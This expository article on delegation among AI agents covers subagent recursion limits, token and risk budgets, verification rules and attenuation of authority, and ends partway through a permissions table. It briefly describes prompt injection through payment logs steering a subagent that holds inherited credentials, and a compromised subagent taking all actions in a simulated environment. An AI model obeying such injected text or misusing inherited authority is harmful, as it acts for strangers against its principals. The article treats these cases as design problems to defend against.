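# Delegation among AI agents: recursion, conflicting instructions and shared resources

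## What one AI agent hands to another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, reads the result and chooses the next step. It repeats this until the task is finished or something stops it. Delegation means giving another agent a task along with the authority and resources to do it. It has become common in programming and research, where one job can involve more text than a single model can process at once. Delegation raises questions familiar from human organisations, such as who may do what, who checks the work and who answers for a mistake. It also raises some unfamiliar ones, because an agent can create a helper in seconds and the helper can create more.

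The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task among other agents and combines their results. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. A delegation chain runs from a principal through each delegating agent to the agent that finally acts. A delegation tree is made up of all the agents that descend from one original request.

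In an invented example, Ana and Ben are developers at the same company, and each has a coding agent. At 14:00 Ana asks hers to fix a payment bug and deploy the fix by 18:00. Ben asks his to upgrade the payment library, the outside package the company's software uses to charge cards. Both agents work in the same repository (the shared store of the company's code) and use the same test runner, a machine that runs the automated tests. They also share an allowance of 10 million tokens, the units of text by which model providers meter use. If Ana's agent starts a subagent to search the payment logs, then Ana, her agent and the subagent form a chain. Ben's agent belongs to a separate delegation tree, which starts with Ben.

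### Subagents and peers

A subagent can work much like a tool. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a research system whose main agent can call a subagent the same way it calls a search engine. The subagent starts with only a brief from the main agent in its context, runs its own searches and returns a report. The main agent reads the report but doesn't see the steps that produced it. Subagents don't have the tool for calling other subagents, so delegation stops after one level. Since both roles can run on the same model, Lan and colleagues prefer to think of the arrangement as one agent managing its own memory. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a similar design in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where a subagent does one bounded subtask, returns its result and terminates.

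Such a subagent has no user of its own. All its permissions come from the principal at the top of the chain. If two subagents disagree, the orchestrator can overrule either one or ask the principal.

Ben's agent has a different relationship to Ana's. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) propose *MPAC*, a protocol for agents that serve different people, and classify groups of agents by whom the agents answer to. A group has a single principal if all its agents answer to the same one, even through an orchestrator. It has several if two or more independent principals each have an agent in the group and none has authority over the others' agents. (Qian and colleagues also let an automated system count as a principal. An advantage of reserving the term for people and organisations is that every chain of delegation then starts with one of them.) In their example, which is close to Ana and Ben's case, one engineer's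 agent patches a security bug in two files while another engineer's agent reorganises those files and a third, and neither agent reports to the other.

An orchestrator can take several things for granted that peer agents cannot. No peer has the authority to settle a dispute. The agents may follow different safety policies or tolerate different risks, and different owners may hold the records of what happened. Each agent may also see different information. In *WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents that work across users, each agent can see and do only what its own user's workspace allows. A workspace comprises the user's files, records, tools and consent rules. Ana's agent may therefore find a changed file in the repository but have no access to the instruction that led to the change.

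The software does not determine which relation holds. Ben's agent could be an exact copy of Ana's and still be a peer. It could even agree to run a test for Ana's agent, but it would do so with permissions from Ben.

### Older accounts of delegation

Computer scientists wrote protocols for handing out tasks long before language models existed. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of processors in which any node could be the manager of some tasks and a contractor for others. His worked example was a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. A manager announces a task with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a closing time for bids. Idle nodes rank the announcements and bid. The manager picks a bidder and sends it an award with the task details. The contractor sends back interim reports if the manager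 requires them, and then a final report. A contractor may divide its task and award the pieces to other nodes, which makes it the manager of those contracts. If a manager terminates a contract, the contractor must end its outstanding subcontracts.

Smith's contract net already had much of present-day delegation, including a tree of tasks and a way to cut off a branch. It hardly dealt with authority, because its nodes were parts of one problem solver. A node's fitness for a task depended on its equipment, position and data, and permission was not an issue.

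Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, came at the subject from the phrase "on behalf of", which they thought the idea of an agent needed and nobody had explained. Among the dimensions they examined were how fully the delegator specifies the task, whether the recipient may delegate further, and who controls the result. A year later Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, wrote a task as a pair

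$$\tau = (\alpha, g)$$

where $\alpha$ is an action and $g$ the state of the world that the action should bring about. In closed delegation the delegator spells out the action and the recipient only executes it. In open delegation the delegator gives a result or an abstract action, and the recipient has to find a plan. "Run this test file" is closed and "fix the payment bug" is open, and an open task always carries some decisions along with it.

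They also distinguish strict from weak delegation, according to whether the recipient has agreed to the task. In strict delegation, the recipient has accepted the task and knows that somebody relies on it. In weak delegation, the delegator counts on something that the other agent will do anyway. For example, Ana's agent delegates weakly if it plans its afternoon on the assumption that Ben's agent will leave the old library in place until evening, and Ben's agent doesn't know that anyone is relying on this.

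Falcone and Castelfranchi also listed the delegator's options for checking the finished work: keep the task, pass it to the recipient, give it to a third agent, or drop it. All of this describes delegation in its most basic form, in which one agent plays a part in another's plan. In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi distinguished this from the narrower kind usual in organisations, in which the delegator also empowers the recipient and passes on resources and some responsibility or duty.

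### The Intelligent AI Delegation framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), starts from the organisational kind of delegation. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task. Under this definition, the sequence also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles, boundaries and intent clear, and gives the parties grounds to trust each other. In ordinary usage, authority is the right to take an action, responsibility is the duty to get the work done, and accountability is the obligation to answer for the result.

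"Transfer" is an awkward word for accountability, because delegating a task makes another agent accountable without releasing the one that delegated it. Suppose A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. B has to check C's work and remains answerable to A for all of it. If C's failure costs A money, A claims from B under their agreement, and B seeks recourse from C. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, more clearly explains the position of the human at the top by separating ownership from delegation. Ownership binds an agent to the person responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. For example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When that period ends, the right lapses, but Alice still owns the agent.

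This scheme works less well in long chains, since nobody can expect Ana to audit a subagent five levels down. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for a new grant of authority.

How much of this apparatus is needed depends on the task. They list eleven task characteristics, including complexity, cost and how subjective success is. Two are especially important later: verifiability, meaning how much effort and resources it takes to check the outcome, and reversibility, meaning how far the effects can be undone. They also exempt tasks so short, safe and certain that negotiating and checking the delegation would take more resources than doing the task.

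Under the framework's defining rule, "contract-first decomposition", a delegator may hand over a task only if the outcome can be precisely verified. If the output would be too subjective or complex to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified with the checks available, such as unit tests or formal proofs. Ana's agent could not delegate "make payments reliable", but it could delegate "write a change that makes this failing test pass". The delegator can inspect the result itself, have a trusted auditor do so, get a cryptographic proof from the recipient, or have several agents judge the result, with those in the majority earning a reward. In the chain from A to C, A checks B's own work and then uses signed statements to check that B verified C's.

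It makes practical sense to settle what counts as done before work begins. Anthropic reports that teams which pair a working agent with a checking agent most often fail because they never define what the check is for, and that a checker told only to see whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. This is a vendor's account of its own experience, and it concerns checking in general. Tomašev and colleagues base their rule on design considerations and don't test it experimentally, so how much it improves delegated work is still an open question.

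### What the verification rule leaves out

Two agents' results can each pass their own tests but fail when combined. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, compiled 155 programming problems, each with two requirements for the same repository. In one of their illustrations, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants support for descending order. Two agents may each rewrite the same line correctly, but in ways that conflict. Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents, working at the same time and unaware of each other, satisfied both requirements in 16% of the problems where the changes collide on the same code and in 57% of those where the two pieces must share an interface. A single agent given both requirements managed 62% and 86%, respectively. Each of the paired agents generally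 passed the tests for its own requirement.

The researchers chose problems in which separate solutions do not simply merge, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such clashes occur in everyday repositories. They do show that checks on single assignments can miss clashes. Within one tree, the orchestrator knows both requirements and can add a test of the combined result. No agent has that role across Ana's tree and Ben's. Contract-first decomposition doesn't cover this case, because it is a rule for a delegator and its recipients, and neither Ana's agent nor Ben's has delegated to the other.

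A correct result also doesn't show how the agent got it. Ana's agent might make its test pass after reading customer records it should not have read, or after using up Ben's share of the tokens. The verification rule alone doesn't cover this. Tomašev and colleagues address it elsewhere in their framework, by monitoring work in progress and limiting permissions.

Some actions can't be properly tested until they've been taken. The best evidence that a payment fix works comes from real customers paying with it, and by then a bad fix has already charged them. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible tasks for this reason. For a deployment, prior approval and a quick way to restore the old version help more than a careful inspection afterwards.

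The hardest tasks to verify are those where splitting does not help. A research question may break into twenty checkable facts, all correct, and the conclusion drawn from them may still be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about subjective work even with precise rubrics and that some errors surface long after the work is accepted, so they add dispute procedures and financial bonds. SearchSwarm only requires subagents to attach a source to every important conclusion so that the main agent can look up any claim it doubts, which falls well short of precise verification. Taken strictly, the rule requiring precise verification would forbid much of the delegation that such research systems now do. It seems more sensible to read it as a reason for closer supervision where checks are weak than as a ban.

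### The parts of an assignment

Tomašev and colleagues require the specification of a delegated task to include roles, resource limits, the frequency of progress reports and the certificates that the recipient must hold. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising agents, likewise treats delegation as a term in a contract and contrasts this with OAuth 2.0, the web standard that lets a user give one service access to data held by another. An OAuth credential establishes what its holder may access, but the holder still needs to know what the job is, when it ends and whom to tell if it goes wrong. A workable assignment has seven parts: the task, the success criteria, the authority, the budget, the deadline, the duty to report, and the permission to delegate further, if any.

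An agent that delegates a task should also explain its background. Lan and colleagues observed that subagents given only a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or reinvestigate what the main agent has already confirmed. Their briefs therefore include why the subtask matters, what is known, what is still uncertain and which approaches have failed. The success criteria should come next, because they define what the task means. The delegating agent should also state both what the subagent may do and what it may not, since an agent with an open-ended task will come across actions that nobody thought to mention.

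An assignment with a budget needs to specify what the agent should do if the budget runs out. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to ask for more resources often, because precise estimates are hard to make in complex settings. A deadline needs a similar provision, or an agent at 17:55 has to guess whether Ana would prefer a late fix or a hasty one. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish recipients that carry out a narrow specification from recipients that may set subgoals and assign them to others. If the assignment doesn't specify whether the recipient may delegate further, the recipient has to choose.

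Ana's assignment, written out in full, might look like this.

| Part | Ana's instruction to her agent |
|---|---|
| Task | When the payment page times out and a customer presses "Pay" again, we sometimes charge the card twice. Find the cause, fix it and deploy the fix. Support has already ruled out a fault at the card provider. |
| Success criteria | A new test reproduces the double charge on the old code and passes on the new code. The full test suite passes on the exact version that goes live. Nothing else changes in production. |
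| Authority | Read the repository and the payment logs. Edit files in the payments folder. Use the shared test runner. Deploy the payment service, and restore the previous version if errors rise. Do not open customer records, issue refunds or change the version of the payment library. |
| Budget | At most 6 million of the 10 million tokens that we share with Ben. |
| Deadline | Live by 18:00 today. If you cannot make it, tell me and leave production alone. |
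| Reporting duty | Message me when you know the cause, before you deploy and once the fix is live. Message me at once if you need anything that this assignment does not allow. |
| Further delegation | You may start subagents, and they may start their own. None of them may do anything that you may not do. You answer to me for all their work. |

Ben's assignment is similar. His agent is to move the payment code to the new version of the library and, as soon as the tests pass, merge the result into the main branch, the copy of the code the company deploys from. It too may use up to 6 million tokens.

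Both assignments are careful, but they can still go wrong. The last row of Ana's makes recursion possible. Her agent's subagents may not exceed its authority (a principle called attenuation), but she has not limited how many there are or how many levels they form. A subagent that searches the logs and finds four suspicious services may start four more agents, each free to do the same. Contract-first decomposition also encourages more subagents and levels, because any piece that is too hard to check is a reason to split the work again.

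The two agents conflict because they share the main branch. If Ben's agent merges the upgrade at 16:30, Ana's agent can't deploy its fix from the current main branch without also deploying the upgrade, and Ana wants nothing else to change in production. Ben's agent will have followed its instructions exactly. Ana's agent can ask it to remove the upgrade, but that request doesn't have Ben's authority.

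Contention occurs when agents need more of a resource than there is, or need it at the same time. The two budgets come to 12 million tokens, but the allowance is 10 million. The test runner is even more limited. Suppose it handles one run at a time and the full suite takes 40 minutes. The two agents together can then fit in six runs between 14:00 and 18:00, and Ana's agent must start its last one before 17:20 to leave any time for deployment. If Ben's agent starts a run at 17:00, the machine is busy until 17:40, which is too late for Ana's agent to start another.

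## Keeping chains of delegation finite and affordable

Ana's assignment sets no limit on the number of subagents. Most delegation trees stop growing anyway, because each agent eventually gets a task small enough to complete alone. But this isn't guaranteed, because a language model decides each time whether to delegate again, usually without information about how many other agents in the tree are making the same decision.

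### Four ways delegation runs away

An agent can pass its whole task to a subagent unchanged. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) point out that the subagent may do the same, and so may each one after it, producing a long chain of agents that have done no work. In a log, each agent in the chain has one child and nearly the same brief as the others, and almost none of them call a tool except to start the next agent.

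A task can also return to an agent already in its chain. Suppose Ana's agent asks a log specialist why customers are paying twice. The log specialist asks a database specialist, who decides that the answer lies in the payment code and sends the question to Ana's agent. This can only happen if agents can contact existing agents. Claude Code allows this, according to Anthropic's documentation, because a subagent can message the agent that launched it, and a message can set a finished agent working again. The delegation log then shows the same agent, or the same question reworded, twice on the path from the root to the newest task. If Ana's agent can't read messages while it waits for its answer, the log gets no new entries.

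Fan-out, the number of subagents that one agent starts, can multiply from level to level even when every brief is different and sensible. In the log, this appears as the number of new agents growing by a roughly constant factor from one level to the next. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes a public bug report of 632 concurrent session loops within a single second and 248 new sessions over two days in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's weekly token allowance ran down roughly 20 to 50 times faster than with a single agent. This is a second-hand account of one incident, so it is little evidence of how common such incidents are.

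Finally, agents can keep splitting or rechecking work that is already good enough. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a case in which the model Qwen3-Coder had to list all pairs of users who met a certain condition. It worked out the list and stored it in a variable, but then kept making model calls and never used the stored answer. In a log, this problem appears as new calls that repeat old inputs while the candidate answer stays the same. Contract-first decomposition encourages splitting, which can also continue after the work is good enough.

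### Limits on depth, fan-out and the total

The depth of a tree is the number of levels below its root agent. If every agent above the bottom level starts $b$ subagents, with $b$ greater than 1, and there are $d$ levels below the root, the number of agents is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}.$$

If each agent starts four subagents, three levels of delegation produce 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. At 200,000 tokens each, they need 17 million tokens, but Ana and Ben have only 10 million between them. Two levels produce 21 agents, which need 4.2 million tokens, within Ana's own cap of 6 million. Removing the third level cuts token use by three-quarters because that level holds 64 of the 85 agents. Keeping three levels but starting only three subagents per agent would still produce 40 agents and use 8 million tokens.

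Developers have chosen different default limits on delegation depth. In June 2026, OpenAI's Codex documentation page, *Subagents*, gave a default of one level and advised users to keep it unless they specifically needed recursion, because a higher limit can turn a broad instruction into repeated fan-out. Anthropic allows three levels in Claude Code. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default of five for the open-source assistant.

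| System | Default levels below the main agent | Default limit on agents at work | At the deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive language models | 1 | One call at a time | A recursive call becomes an ordinary model call |
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 open threads | The subagent can't start another |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 running subagents per session | The subagent loses the tool for starting others and does the work itself |
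| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children per agent | The subagent has no tools for starting others |

A per-agent limit on children does little to contain a deep tree. If each agent can spawn five children, a tree with five levels below the root can reach 3,906 agents, including the root. OpenClaw also gives each nested orchestrator its own slots for running children, so they don't compete with the root's children for slots.

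Claude Code allows at most 20 subagents to run at the same time across a whole session, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. If each subagent took ten minutes and Ana's agent kept all 20 places filled from 14:00 to 18:00, it would run 480 subagents and, at 200,000 tokens each, use 96 million tokens. The number running at once can also exceed 20, because a finished subagent that resumes work takes a place without any check, as does a fork (a subagent that inherits the whole conversation) that the user starts by command.

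The total therefore needs its own limit, which should count every restart and replacement. A depth limit cuts off an agent that passes on its whole task, but it can't stop an orchestrator that starts one checker after another, since the checkers are all at the same level. Limits on retries and time help in that case. Ehrlich and Blackman's system has a tool that applies one prompt to every item in a list. It retries a failed item up to a set number of times, then marks it as an error. For one kind of batch job, Codex stops each worker after 1,800 seconds by default.

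### What extra depth buys

A depth limit makes results worse if deeper trees do better work. Some of the most direct evidence comes from recursive language models, which Zhang and colleagues designed for texts too long for a model to read at once. The text is stored in a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that inspects parts of the text and, if the depth limit allows, calls a model on them. At depth 0 the model can use code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can also call an ordinary language model. At greater depths it can call another recursive model, which has its own environment and can make further calls.

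The researchers tested depths 0 to 3 on four tasks. One of them, OOLONG-Pairs, requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text. With GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls, the score on this task rose from 43.9 at depth 0 to 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 at depths 1, 2 and 3, and the average cost at those three depths stayed between $0.33 and $0.39. On questions about a code repository, the same combination peaked at 66 at depth 2 and fell to 58 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder's score on the repository questions fell from 66 with no calls to 44 at depth 3, though a second level of calls helped it considerably on questions that combine several documents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in its average score to syntax errors, which it had more chances to make with each further level of calls.

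Daren Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the work with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of recursion improved accuracy on complex reasoning. Adding a second level, or using any recursion on simple retrieval, lowered accuracy, and in one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. The models in both studies are at least about a year old, and newer ones may handle depth better. For now, the results favour starting with one level and adding another only if measurements on the actual task show a gain.

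Depth also turned out to be a poor guide to the number of calls. For a single simple task, Qwen3-Coder made hundreds to thousands of calls, while GPT-5 made about ten. Zhang and colleagues added a few lines to Qwen3-Coder's prompt to request more material in each call. This helped but did not limit the number of calls, and they leave the problem of exploding call costs to future work.

### A budget that children can't enlarge

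Counting agents gives only a rough idea of the cost, because agents vary in how much they consume. When GPT-5 ran at depth 2 on OOLONG, a task of labelling and counting the entries in a long text, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25, so a few runs must have cost many times the average.

One way to control spending is to let the whole tree draw on a single account. Vaughan describes such a budget in Codex, a shared ledger that adds up the weighted token use of every agent thread in a session. This is easy to run, but one runaway branch can drain the account before the others have finished, leaving the orchestrator with no tokens to combine their results. The alternative is for each agent to divide its own allotment among its children. If agent $v$ holds $B_v$ tokens, spends $s_v$ itself and gives $B_u$ to each child $u$, the rule is

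$$s_v + \sum_u B_u \le B_v.$$

If every agent from the root down follows the rule, the whole tree uses no more than the root's allotment. Molly Wang (2026) applies the same inequality to a risk budget in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*.

The ledger has to be out of the agents' reach, and the software that runs them has to reserve the tokens before a subagent starts. Checking the balance and deducting from it must also be a single operation. Otherwise two agents can each see that 300,000 tokens remain and each start a subagent that needs 200,000. A child that runs short can ask its parent for more, but the parent can give only what it still holds. (How Ana and Ben should divide the 10 million between them is a separate problem.)

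Any such budget eventually stops a runaway tree, because every agent uses some of it, but this can take a long time. If reading a brief and starting another agent takes 5,000 tokens, Ana's 6 million would allow a chain of 1,200 agents that each pass on the whole task.

### Checking a new task against its ancestors

Stopping a delegation loop as soon as it forms costs less than letting it run until the budget is spent. To make this possible, each task can carry a list of the agents above it and a fingerprint of each agent's task (a short code computed from the task's text). Before each new delegation, the software checks the recipient and task against this list and refuses the delegation if both exactly match an entry.

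If all recipients come from a fixed roster of $n$ agents and none may appear twice in a chain, no chain can have more than $n$ agents. This limit no longer holds if agents can create new agents, because each new agent has a new identity. The system must then detect repeated tasks instead of repeated agents, which is harder. "Find out why customers pay twice" and "investigate duplicate charges" describe the same task but have different fingerprints. A language model could compare their meanings, but it would sometimes be wrong, and some repetition is deliberate. For example, Ana's agent might ask a second subagent to look for the cause independently. An exact copy sent back up the chain should probably fail outright. For a near match, it seems better to ask the delegating agent what has changed since the task first came up.

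To catch repeated checking, the software has to compare a new task with finished tasks elsewhere in the tree as well as with its ancestors. A tenth checker, for example, repeats the work of its nine siblings.

### The scope-reduction rule

*LCM* describes Lossless Context Management, a memory system for coding agents that includes a rule against endless delegation. Before a subagent can start another, it must state what work it is handing over and what work it will keep. If it can't name any work it will keep, the software rejects the request and tells it to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that the system needs no depth limit, because each level has strictly less responsibility than the one above and delegation must therefore end in direct work.

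Their argument follows a standard way of proving that a computer program stops, which is to find a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. Suppose each task has a size $r$, a positive whole number, and an agent may delegate only tasks smaller than its own:

$$r(\text{child}) < r(\text{parent}).$$

If each agent is assigned a size that is a positive whole number smaller than its parent's, a chain that starts at size 12 can contain at most 12 agents. If every agent also starts only a finite number of subagents, the whole tree is finite. The size can be the number of levels still allowed, or a token balance from which every new agent takes at least a fixed amount. A quantity that keeps falling may still never run out, as when a fraction goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on. Without a quantity that must run out, a recursive system may never return an answer. *Recursive Models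 for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) leaves the output undefined in its formal definition if execution never gets back to the root, and its experiments ran for a finite number of iterations.

A scope written in ordinary language doesn't meet the condition. Ana's log subagent could hand over "find out why cards are charged twice" and keep "write up the findings". Its child could hand over "identify the cause of duplicate charges" and keep "check the write-up". Each has kept something but passed on the whole investigation. A model could judge whether each scope is really smaller, but the proof would depend on that model never making a mistake. Even if each scope really is smaller, the splitting can go on indefinitely, for example from an hour of logs to half an hour to a quarter of an hour. A task also sometimes ought to grow, since an agent that searches one service may find good reason to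 search four more.

The proof does work if the scope is a finite set that software can count. Suppose the payments folder contains 12 files, and each subagent may hand over some but not all of the files it received. Then no chain can have more than 12 agents. The drawback is that a subagent could no longer have a child re-examine all its files with a different question, which is a normal step in looking for a bug.

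The rule also has three exemptions. The root agent may delegate without declaring anything, which by itself adds only one level. Read-only exploration agents are exempt because they can't start subagents. The exemption for parallel tasks is more troublesome because it can still allow nested delegation. Ehrlich and Blackman reason that splitting work among siblings creates no nested chain, but each sibling is itself a subagent. If it has the same tool, it can split its own task in parallel, and so can its children. A subagent could then avoid the declaration by handing over two tasks rather than one. With two children per agent, the tenth level alone would have 1,024 agents. A version of their list tool that starts a full subagent for each item has a similar problem, because those subagents can use the tool again. Ehrlich and Blackman report no infinite recursion there and suggest this is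 probably because each level works on a smaller unit, such as the files within a repository. That plausibly describes normal use, but the tool doesn't enforce it.

They also observed no runaway delegation in their evaluation and took this as confirmation that the rule is sufficient. But the evaluation, which used OOLONG, barely tested the rule because their agent mostly sent entries to single model calls, which can't delegate. Asking a subagent what it will keep takes little compute and probably prevents some pointless handovers, but it should be backed by a numerical limit.

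### When trees grow at random

Real trees are irregular, and the usual model for them is a branching process, in which each agent independently starts a random number of subagents. If the average is $m$, the expected number of agents at level $k$ is $m^k$. The expected total is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \quad \text{for } m < 1.$$

An average $m$ of 0.5 gives an expected total of two agents, and 0.9 gives ten. At 0.98 the expected total is 50, which at 200,000 tokens each would use all 10 million tokens. At 1 or above, the expected total is infinite. When $m$ is close to 1, a small change in how readily agents delegate can therefore greatly change token use.

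Tree sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of subagents each agent creates follows a Poisson distribution (a common model for random counts) with a mean of 0.9, the average tree has ten agents, but about 4% of trees grow past 50. Designers can reasonably aim to keep $m$ below 1, but doing so can't replace a hard limit on each running tree.

### Separating search from authority

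The limits so far treat all agents alike. But a subagent that deploys a bad fix can charge customers twice, while one that reads a copy of the repository can waste tokens. Molly Wang's scheme, progressive risk vesting, therefore distinguishes two trees. The sandbox tree contains all the agents. At first, they can search and draft, but controls outside the agents prevent them from causing the harm in question. The authority tree contains only the agents that have received permission for an action that could cause that harm. The sandbox tree can grow within its compute limits, and an agent draws on a shared risk budget only when it gets real authority.

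In her branching model, an agent with authority starts $m$ sandboxed candidates on average, and each receives authority with probability $s$. The average number of children with authority is

$$\mathcal{R}_A = ms.$$

The authority tree will thus tend to die out even if each agent starts three candidates on average, as long as fewer than one in three receives authority.

Let $p$ be the probability that any one agent with authority causes a catastrophe, and $h$ the probability that the whole tree causes none. For the tree to be harmless, its root must be harmless and so must the subtree under each child. This gives

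$$h = (1-p)\,\psi(h),$$

where $\psi(h)$ is the average of $h^K$ over the random number $K$ of children with authority. When more than one value of $h$ satisfies the equation, the largest is the right one. Wang solved it for Poisson trees. The table gives the probability of at least one catastrophe; the middle value in the last column comes from her approximation for small $p$.

| $\mathcal{R}_A$ | Harm if $p$ = 0.5% | Harm if $p$ = 0.001% |
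|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

Below 1, making each agent safer reduces the total risk in proportion. At exactly 1, the total risk falls only with the square root of $p$. Above 1, making agents safer hardly helps, because there is a 51.1% chance that the authority tree never dies out, and an endless series of small risks ends in harm. This minimum risk exists only in the model, since no real tree is endless. A limit on depth removes it, but Wang notes that the limit doesn't by itself bring the risk down to any particular level. Real failures also often have a shared cause. If all the agents use the same defective tool, reducing their separate risks won't remove the risk from the tool.

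The risk budget itself doesn't depend on the branching model. The root starts with an allowance $\delta$, say a 5% chance of catastrophe over the whole job. Before approving action $i$, a governor outside the agents needs a valid upper bound $a_i$ on the action's chance of causing catastrophe, given everything known at that moment. It deducts $a_i$ from the allowance and refuses any action that the balance can't cover. Since the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances,

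$$P(\text{any catastrophe}) \le \sum_i a_i \le \delta.$$

This holds for a tree of any shape, even if its agents fail together. At 1% per action, the 5% allowance covers five actions, and a retry after a failed deployment counts as a new action.

All of this depends on the bounds $a_i$ being valid, and Wang shows how they can fail. Suppose half of all branches are harmless and half carry a 2% risk. A monitor that assigns every branch a 1% risk is right on average. But if the parent agent tends to activate difficult or suspicious branches, the ones that reach the governor may all carry the 2% risk. Five such branches would use up the 5% allowance by the monitor's estimate, while their true risks add up to 10%. Wang's theorem assumes valid bounds and doesn't explain how to obtain them.

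She also simulated 200,000 episodes to compare charging for risk when a branch starts with charging at activation. In each episode, a parent generated candidates, scored them with some error and activated the best. With a 5% risk budget and a 1% charge per branch, charging at the start allowed at most five candidates. When only the activated candidate was charged for, the best number of candidates was 14, and the average value of the result, after a deduction for search, rose from 0.697 to 0.737. The gain follows from the assumptions that the deduction for extra search is small and the scores are informative, and Wang says these synthetic studies don't estimate the safety of real agents. Separate limits on compute are still necessary because a sandbox tree can grow without end while causing no harm of the specified kind.

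For Ana, this suggests letting many agents look for the bug but very few access production. She could replace the last row of her assignment with the following.

> You may start up to four subagents in all, and each of them may start up to four more, which may not start any. There may be at most 21 agents including you, and a restarted agent counts as a new one. Give each subagent no more than 200,000 tokens, and keep the rest of the 6 million for combining their work, testing and deploying. A subagent that delegates must list the files it is handing over, and may not hand over all of its files. Subagents work on copies of the code. Only you may deploy. If a limit stops any part of the work, tell me what is unfinished.

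The software that runs the agents would have to enforce the numbers, since a subagent may misread an instruction or never receive it. The last sentence addresses the risk that a partial report will be mistaken for a complete one. Suppose the log subagent finds six suspicious services but may start only four children. It can search the other two services itself, but if it runs out of tokens first, its report will cover only some of the six. When a Claude Code subagent reaches its turn limit, the software marks its output as partial. Without such a mark, Ana's agent could read "no fault found" in four services as meaning that all six had been cleared.

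## Limiting the authority each agent can pass on

Ana's revised assignment allows up to 21 agents but permits only one of them to deploy. If all 21 use the same login, the other 20 are also able to deploy, and the only safeguard is that they follow the instruction.

### The confused deputy

This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code for a machine) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and told the compiler to put the output there. The user apparently had no permission to write to that directory, but the compiler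 did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names would not have helped, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not give one.

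The same thing can happen with an agent. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has that access for its administrative work, so it runs the query.

A subagent that inherits its parent's credentials is in a similar position to the compiler. Suppose Ana's log subagent uses the login of Ana's agent. It only needs to read logs, but the login also permits deployment. Payment logs can contain text that strangers typed into the payment page, and a language model may mistake such text for an instruction (prompt injection). A subagent that follows this text uses Ana's rights on behalf of a stranger who has none in her company.

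In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how three popular agent frameworks limit authority by default. They ran a scripted hijacked agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three confined the agent to its task, and none is presented as doing so, since they leave authorisation to the developer. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subagent with a shared credential could take all 8,100 actions in the environment, compared with an average of 1.5 when it had a token for its own subtask. The exact ratio is weak evidence, because the environment was synthetic and both researchers work for a company that sells such controls. But the damage possible with a shared credential grows with the size of the organisation, while a task-specific token limits it to the task.

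### Intersecting the delegator's scope with the role's

Attenuation, the rule against passing on more authority than one has, prevents this kind of inheritance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces it to research on capabilities in operating systems. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a version for chains of agents. Let $p_0$ be the human and $p_i$ the agent at step $i$. Then

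$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i),$$

where $S(p_{i-1})$ is the delegator's scope and $S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$ is what the new agent's role allows. A scope lists permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data and forbidden combinations of actions. The operation $\sqcap$ keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it keeps every prohibition from either one. Software outside the agents does the calculation.

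In Ana's case, her agent might start a repair subagent, which starts a log subagent.

| Agent | What its role allows | What it may do in this chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | Read code and payment logs, write code, test, deploy | The same |
| Repair subagent | Read code and payment logs, write code, test | The same |
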